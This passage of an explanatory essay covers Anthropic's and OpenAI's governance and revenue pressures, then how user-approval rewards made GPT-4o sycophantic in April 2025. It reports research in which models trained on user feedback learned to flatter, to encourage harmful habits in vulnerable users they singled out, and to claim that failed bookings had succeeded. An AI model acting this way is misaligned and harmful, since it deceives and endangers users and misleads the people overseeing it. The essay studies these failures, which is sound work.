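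On either account, outside investors can no longer abolish the trust without the founders. In the imagined dispute, four founders can direct the Class F share, but the rule NPR describes requires all seven to approve a dissolution, so one co-founder who agreed with the trustees could save the trust. If the rule still requires seven approvals after a founder has died or left, dissolving the trust without its consent would be almost impossible. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders are gone.

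Delaware's usual procedure for charter changes could also protect the trust. If Anthropic's board had to propose dissolving the trust before shareholders voted on it, the trust's four directors could refuse. The founders' route works only if the terms let them and the shareholders act without the board, just as the old failsafe let shareholders act without the trustees.

Even then, trustees seeking a three-month delay could get a good part of it before losing their powers, because organizing a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks. But they would have to be willing to lose the trust over one decision, and trustees who expected that outcome might not try.

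### Arguments over the design

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School sees the possibility of dissolution as the main weakness. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". His concern is strongest if employees have a decisive vote, because a delay could lower the price of their stock. But many of them joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, so nobody can be sure how they would vote. Employees can also pressure a board without a formal vote, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they helped force Altman's return.

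Anthropic's investors and clients asked at the time whether the same thing could happen there. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His assurance looks too strong under the present structure, because four directors elected by people with no stake in the company could still vote to dismiss its chief executive, and the staff could still threaten to leave.

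Fried and Reiter, who studied both companies, worry about trustees who do too much as well as those who do too little. In EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" because they override investors without answering to them. Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

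Fried and Reiter place OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same category. Two cases are not much evidence, and both involved a sudden public break. For about two decades before 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private, so guardians of this kind can last a long time if they avoid open conflict. Still, the argument suggests that trustees who force a delay could leave the company less careful than before, for instance if the founders respond by abolishing the trust. Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could dismiss the guardians, a power they called a "kill switch". If NPR has the new rule right, investors lost the ability to use that power on their own when Anthropic went public.

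Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people, objected partly to the loss of investor power. In an October letter to Dario Amodei, reported in CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, he asked Anthropic to delay the listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. He repeated the warning in November, and the headline of Al Bayan's report, *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, cited the weakening of shareholders' rights. Anthropic went ahead with the listing on 19 November.

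The city's funds had only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic when he wrote, but they track stock indices. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that his office told AFP the funds would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined those indices. An index investor cannot easily sell in protest, and at Anthropic it cannot win a vote against the founders either. It keeps the right to sue over the balancing duty, but such a suit is hard to win.

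Levine's concerns about safety and shareholder power may conflict. More accountable directors might take investors' worries about catastrophic risk more seriously, but the same investors could also punish a board that held back a profitable model. Anthropic's defence of its structure rests on that danger. In the filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports, and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Anthropic also told investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult, so a buyer who wanted Claude without the safety commitments could not take control simply by outbidding everyone else on the stock market.

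The Straits Times cites Meta as a counterexample to this argument. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution than the company's leaders did. Protection from investors lets founders do what they prefer, so it serves the public only while they are more careful than their shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay releasing its Mythos model for several months in 2026. He added that they had felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

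## How funding, spending commitments and employee shares create pressure for revenue

Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but the company still has to pay its suppliers and keep engineers who could take jobs elsewhere. This pressure does not depend on any legal duty to shareholders. A board that is free to block the flattering chatbot update still has to consider how the company will pay for the computers it has ordered and whether its engineers will stay.

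### Funding with conditions

OpenAI accepted two large investments whose terms depended on a change to its legal structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, and press reports said investors could ask for their money back if it did not complete the change within two years. In spring 2025 it agreed to a funding round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

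These terms gave investors no vote on the restructuring, but they made it expensive to refuse. The $20 billion at stake in the second round was more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) puts at $13.1 billion. OpenAI's managers already wanted the change, so the terms probably did not alter their minds. The terms mattered more to the nonprofit's directors, who could no longer keep the profit cap without accepting a budget shortfall, and to the attorneys general, who knew that blocking the deal could damage the charity's main asset. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline.

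Anthropic has agreed to a financing deal that penalizes it for missing revenue conditions. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, summarizing a Fortune report, describes a March 2026 deal that lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) to the chip company Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes can convert into shares at a 15 percent discount to the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost about $1.7 billion more a year. Anthropic could afford this at its present size, but the penalty would come when sales were already disappointing and the board had the least room to hold back a profitable product.

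### What the computing bills imply

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Earlier counts were lower because they included different deals. In October, The New York Times counted as much as $807 billion, some of it conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

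Payments run until 2045, so the yearly burden depends on the schedule. Let K be the commitments due in a period, T the length of the period in years and c the share of revenue the company spends on computing. Then:

yearly revenue needed = K / (T × c)

Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. The table assumes that this share stays the same, that the commitments are its only computing cost, and that payments start on 1 October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half the total is due through 2030, and the table's last row uses that figure.

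| Assumed term | Commitments due per year | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sum, spread evenly to the end of 2045 (19.25 years) | $47 billion | $85 billion |
| Year to September 2027 | $71 billion | $129 billion |
| Half the sum, to the end of 2030 (4.25 years) | $106 billion | $193 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. To average $193 billion a year through 2030 with straight-line growth, its revenue would have to reach almost $320 billion a year by the end of 2030. If Anthropic spent a larger share of revenue on computing, such as 80 percent, the required average would fall to about $132 billion, but only a fifth of revenue would be left for everything else.

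Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not customers come. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which reports on an earlier draft covering six partners, says that about 80 percent of that sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic said of its largest cloud deal, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Many of its customers, however, can reduce their spending or stop at any time, as the Los Angeles Times column on the prospectus points out.

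Anthropic has about $250 billion in reserve. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale to business partners raised roughly $105 billion more. If its revenue never grew again and about half of it continued to go on costs other than computing, Anthropic would have about $145 billion from sales to spend on computing by the end of 2030. Even with the reserve, it would be roughly $55 billion short of what it owes by then. Cancelling some of its more flexible contracts could close much of that gap.

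Anthropic can afford to delay a model for several months, or to turn down an update that would bring in more subscribers. Its commitments would become a serious constraint if caution slowed its growth year after year, since the other half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. Its reserve gives it more freedom than its critics usually acknowledge, but it can spend that money only once to make up for lost sales.

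OpenAI's spending plans depend on rapid revenue growth and outside funding. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) describes a company presentation, seen by the Financial Times, that forecasts revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77 percent a year. Over the five years, OpenAI expected to take in $840 billion and spend $856 billion on computing alone. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports another $262 billion of spending, which leaves a gap of $278 billion, or about $56 billion a year, that must come from investors or lenders. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March would run out by 2028.

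That plan already assumes very fast growth. If revenue came in 10 percent below forecast and costs stayed the same, the gap would widen by $84 billion, to $362 billion. OpenAI would then have to ask investors for more money just after missing its targets.

Those forecasts rely on consumers continuing to like ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's user growth slowed after GPT-5 and that the "warmer" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later restored it. This evidence is second-hand, and growth may have recovered for other reasons. But if OpenAI's managers believe that warmth restored growth, they have a financial reason to favour it in a model, and the flattering update was also warm.

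### The value of staff shares

Anthropic's listing made many of its employees millionaires. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a CNBC estimate that employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion at the offer price, an average of around $44 million for each of some 5,300 workers. Holdings vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold more than $1 million, but it counts only vested shares and assumes a lower company valuation. Neither firm had access to individual holdings.

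Weinberg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The total used for that percentage probably includes unexercised staff options and restricted shares. Without them, the founders' share is closer to 14 percent.

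If the shares fell 10 percent below the offer price, employees would lose about $23 billion, an average of more than $4 million each. An engineer who wants to hold back a model therefore argues against the financial interests of almost all their colleagues, as well as their own.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who already has $50 million can resign over a safety dispute without financial worry, and may care little about another $5 million. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day, and can sell up to 35 percent more after the company reports its 2026 results. The second window gives thousands of people a reason to want good results on that date, though the share price matters less to them once they have sold.

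Employees who plan to give shares away still have an interest in the share price. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one they give. An employee who cares only about malaria wants the price to rise, because it determines how many mosquito nets the gift will buy. The same applies to the founders, who have made a non-binding pledge to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

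The founders can also sell or give away up to 98 percent of the shares they held at the listing and keep their votes in the company that directs the Class F share. A founder who gave up that many shares would have little to lose financially from a cautious decision. This might alarm investors, who usually count on founders to lose money alongside them.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal control as a board can have. The nonprofit ran the business, no shareholder could remove its directors, and Microsoft had invested about $13 billion without getting a board seat. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

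The board's decision to dismiss Altman lasted less than a week. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models and supplied the computers that ran them, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman was back by the following Wednesday, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

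The directors controlled a company whose value lay mostly in people who could leave and computers that someone else owned. They never lost a vote or a lawsuit, but if they had held out, the nonprofit might have kept its authority over a company with few researchers left, while an ordinary listed company employed the rest.

Money was one reason for the staff's reaction to Altman's firing. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out much of that value. But the board had also barely explained its decision, and many employees were loyal to Altman. Nobody can separate these motives, and employees without shares might also have signed the letter demanding his return.

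The episode is also an imperfect test of the conflict between mission and profit. A law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its authority, and that its decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If a board dismissed a chief executive over a specific danger and published its evidence, more of the staff might support it, but the company would still need computing power from suppliers that wanted the product to sell. Anthropic has the same problem. It depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it told investors that these companies are also its shareholders, customers, distributors and competitors.

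### Effects of a public listing

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors will pay such a price only if they expect years of rapid growth, so the price could fall sharply even after a good year if growth is slower than they expected.

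Now that it is listed, Anthropic must publish results every quarter, and investors will react to them within minutes. In its last results before the listing, revenue had risen by about 45 percent in three months, but Mowshowitz still called this poor growth and blamed it partly on models that users liked less than OpenAI's. Private investors also watch revenue, but they meet the company only occasionally and usually cannot sell their shares the same day. Managers and staff at a listed company immediately see how a delayed product affects the share price.

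Listing also exposes a company to suits over what it tells investors. Federal law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company over a materially false statement or omission in its registration documents, without proving that it meant to mislead them. Investors can also sue over later statements, but they must show intent or recklessness. Delaware's safe harbor does not cover these claims, because they concern the accuracy of the company's statements and not the balancing duty.

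Investors could have a strong claim against an AI company that told them it had finished testing a model for dangerous abilities while the tests were still running, if the model then caused harm and the shares fell. The risk of such a suit gives companies a reason to be accurate about safety, but also a reason to promise less, because it is harder to prove in court that a company broke a vague commitment. Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, beginning with the danger that its models might act in harmful ways nobody had asked for.

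The prospectus also warned that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that go against investors' financial interests and lower the value of the public's shares, according to The Straits Times. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe and saying "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

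A shareholder who bought after reading that warning will find it hard to claim that a cautious decision surprised them. But the warning only allows Anthropic to make sacrifices and does not commit it to any. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be natural in a document written to sell shares. Amodei's later promise was more definite, though he did not say what evidence would make him confident.

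OpenAI has put off these pressures by staying private. Altman attributed the delay in going public to safety, but Tom's Hardware reports that some experts suspect the company is also worried about how public investors would value it, given its large losses. Both explanations may be true.

### Whether revenue serves the mission

AI companies often reply that revenue makes their mission possible. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does, and that a careful developer should be among those who build it, because they will learn how it fails and influence how others build it. They conclude that this developer has to succeed commercially, since building such AI costs more than donors will give.

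Part of the argument that AI safety research requires expensive, advanced models is well supported. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Anthropic researchers who planned to train a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Outsiders without access to an advanced model could not have done the same work. OpenAI's decision to stop relying on donations in 2019 supports the view that developing such models costs more than donations can cover.

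Amodei makes the stronger claim that careful work itself brings in customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models they can control and understand. This is plausible for a bank that checks the code it buys. Anthropic's growth is consistent with his claim but does not show that customers were paying for safety. Its weaker third quarter had more to do with how capable its models seemed. Some of its revenue also comes from conduct it forbids. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

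More seriously, the argument can justify almost any compromise that raises revenue. A developer's good influence depends on the chance p that it becomes a leader and the chance q that it will then behave more carefully than whoever would have led instead. Suppose a company starts with p at 20 percent and q at 80 percent, so its chance of doing good this way is 16 percent. If a series of commercial compromises raises p to 25 percent but lowers q to 60 percent, that chance falls to 15 percent, even though the company is more successful. Managers can see p in their sales figures, but estimating q requires them to judge their own future character, which they are badly placed to do.

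In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the decline in q an "amoral drift", which can happen even when shareholders have good intentions. Suppose a million people each own one share in a company that refuses to release a harmful product, and each would give up $100 to keep it that way. A bidder who plans to release the product offers $10 a share above the market price. Each shareholder knows that refusing to sell will almost certainly not stop the takeover, so they all sell, and the bidder releases a product that each of them would have paid to keep off the market.

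*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that their unusual structures might not withstand the profit motive. Anthropic's founder share now blocks the takeover in the example, but the same logic can still apply to its staff. An engineer who objects to a release knows that one resignation will rarely stop it, and that leaving means giving up unvested shares.

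The Los Angeles Times column cites Google as a precedent. Google went public in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil", and seven years later the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about privacy. Google settled that case and a later one without admitting wrongdoing. One company's record cannot establish a general rule, and Google might have made the same choices had it stayed private. Its founders also kept control through shares with extra votes, so outside shareholders could not have forced those choices on them.

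In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI, and said Anthropic had shown it was "possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Yet Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Anthropic can hold both positions consistently, because customers would move to a less careful developer if it slowed alone. But it then has to use its influence to persuade competitors to slow down too, and OpenAI, whose cash is due to run out by 2028, can afford a slowdown less easily than Anthropic can.

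## How user approval trained GPT-4o to flatter

Pressure for growth changes a chatbot only if it affects how engineers train the model or which version managers release. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in which both steps went wrong. OpenAI published two accounts of the update within about a week of its release, and two New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. These sources explain in some detail how OpenAI trained a model to flatter its users, apparently without anyone intending it, but they are much less clear about whether it did so for money.

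### The update and its withdrawal

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model's personality every few months. Engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one new version.

OpenAI wanted the April update to help GPT-4o make better use of feedback, fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that one change was a new reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal was used alongside others that scored answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with OpenAI's Model Spec.

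The candidate versions then went through the usual checks and did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Under the Model Spec, the model was supposed to avoid sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it in its release process.

OpenAI next ran an A/B test on a small number of users. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

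Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI released the update because of what it called "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

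OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. In a more worrying case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites from Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged people towards impulsive actions.

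By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH was the default for only a few days, but its replacement was still sycophantic, though less so, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

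Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases that reporters collect can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened anyway. But they suggest that the problem went beyond one bad update, because people were having these conversations throughout the spring and summer.

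OpenAI promised to treat problems of model behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most, since it would have stopped the April release. But OpenAI made it only to the public, and outsiders cannot see when a tester's objection has stopped a release.

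OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help when users eventually notice they got bad advice, but it would do little for someone who becomes attached to a flattering chatbot and stays satisfied with it for years.

### How the weights decide

A simple example shows how a signal that is usually useful can make a model flatter. All the numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w in the total and quality has the rest, then:

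score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. They tie when w is one third, and above that the flattering answer scores higher. The last column of the table uses the first section's formula for how training shifts the odds between two answers. It assumes that the model starts out giving each answer half the time and that β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.05.

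| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 88% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 turns a mostly candid model into one that nearly always flatters. The engineers may think of the change as listening more to users.

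OpenAI believed that several changes in the update had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The same example can show this if the two weights vary separately. The flattering answer leads by 0.4 on approval and trails by 0.2 on quality, so it wins whenever approval's weight is more than half of quality's. Suppose quality starts with a weight of 1 and approval with 0.3. One team raises approval's weight to 0.45, and another team's change happens to cut quality's to 0.8. Tested alone, each change leaves approval's weight below half of quality's, so neither team finds a problem. With both changes in place, approval's weight is 0.45 and half of quality's is 0.4, so the model starts to flatter.

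OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain it more simply, saying that the company had put too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked. Both explanations are consistent with the example.

In practice, engineers also have no true quality scores, only the judgments of raters or other AI models, and a confident answer can mislead both. OpenAI was right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the advice was good.

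OpenAI used user approval both to train the April update and to decide whether to release it. The A/B test was supposed to check the training, but it largely measured what the training had overweighted, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on it. In this process, only the testers on the Model Behavior team judged the answers by a different standard, and OpenAI overruled them.

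### What researchers had already found

GPT-4o's flattery should not have been a complete surprise. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and its researchers then published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), a study of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when challenged this way. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower accuracy by as much as 27 percent.

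To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which paid raters had chosen the better answer. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

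The ratings rewarded both agreement and accuracy, which became a problem when the two conflicted. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the model that Anthropic had used to score answers when it trained Claude 2. The model scored a well-written answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually outscored the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

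The study attributes only part of the sycophancy to ratings. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy also fell when the researchers used the scoring model to select answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to what OpenAI would do five months later. They trained Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users played by other language models. In one setting, the user was tempted by a harmful habit and gave good feedback to a chatbot that encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, hit an error the user could not see, and got worse feedback if it admitted the failure. Llama 3 almost always behaved well at first, but within a few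 rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

The most worrying result came from a test in which only 2 percent of the simulated users were easy to sway and the rest rewarded honest advice. The model learned to identify that 2 percent from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while it advised everyone else properly.

An A/B test would be a poor way to catch a model like that. Suppose users approve of 70 percent of answers, and a new version raises approval to 95 percent among the vulnerable 2 percent while treating everyone else exactly as before. Average approval rises to 70.5 percent, so the test shows a small improvement.

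Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem too. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the benchmark scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling.

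Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real product. It does show that a model can learn to give harmful answers even when only a small minority of users reward them, if it can identify those users.

### What flattering advice does to people

A company deciding on an update needs to know whether flattery does any harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on disputes between people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read one reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

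Participants who got flattering replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by about 62, 43 and 25 percent in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which most closely resemble ordinary use, but were still clear after a single chat.

People still preferred the flattering chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study's 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports figures from two of the three experiments. Participants rated the quality of flattering answers 9 percent higher, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 percent more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. OpenAI measured similar things in its A/B test. On this evidence, a company that compares two versions by ratings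 and return visits will tend to choose the one that leaves users less willing to apologize.

In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and told the other the opposite, so no participant talked to a balanced one. Some of the 13 percent gap may reflect dislike of a chatbot that always finds fault, and a tactful, candid one might do much better. The study also recorded only what participants said they intended to do, not whether they apologized.

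Cheng and colleagues also measured how common the behaviour was. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The GPT-4o version in this test dated from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

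### Measurements from 2026

Models now differ widely in how much they flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. The rates ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent.

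These companies all train on human or AI feedback, yet their models differ greatly, so it is hard to argue that flattery is an unavoidable result of the method. The rates come from messages designed to elicit flattery and are much higher than anyone should expect in everyday use. The measure also doesn't penalize a model for disputing true claims, so the best scores may partly reflect a tendency to disagree. The companies had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in October.

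Measured rates of sycophancy vary with the definition used. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which, when a user plainly stated a wrong opinion, the model agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average. Family averages ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models flatter some people more than others. Users who gave no sign of being open to disagreement got inappropriate agreement 34 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for users who seemed very open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, but by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that memory made flattery worse in some conversations but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.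 The Meta experiment makes a broad effect more plausible, although its profiles described invented people and real memories are less complete.

The same study complicates the usual account of ratings. The researchers measured how often the preferred answer in three collections of human judgments was more agreeable than the rejected one.

| Who made the judgments | Preferred answer more agreeable | No difference | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
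|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters imagining they had asked the question (Anthropic's HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Members of the public comparing chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Raters in five countries, in a project on diverse values (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like agreement.

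The ratings support their conclusion, but training can amplify a weak preference. In the first row, when one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59 percent of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, the reward model would score the agreeable one about 0.35 points higher. With β at 0.25, training would then raise the agreeable answer's share of replies from 50 percent to about 80 percent. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the actual effect would be smaller. The Meta researchers trained no model on these ratings, so they could not measure that effect.

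The differences between the three collections matter more for OpenAI's case. On moral claims that were wrong, the public judges in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Thumbs-up clicks are more like the Chatbot Arena judgments, because they come from ordinary users rating replies to their own questions, often about their own conduct. A company can reduce the pressure to flatter by choosing whose judgments it trains on, but careful raters in five countries have to be recruited and paid, while user clicks are free and plentiful.

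### Whether profit was the motive

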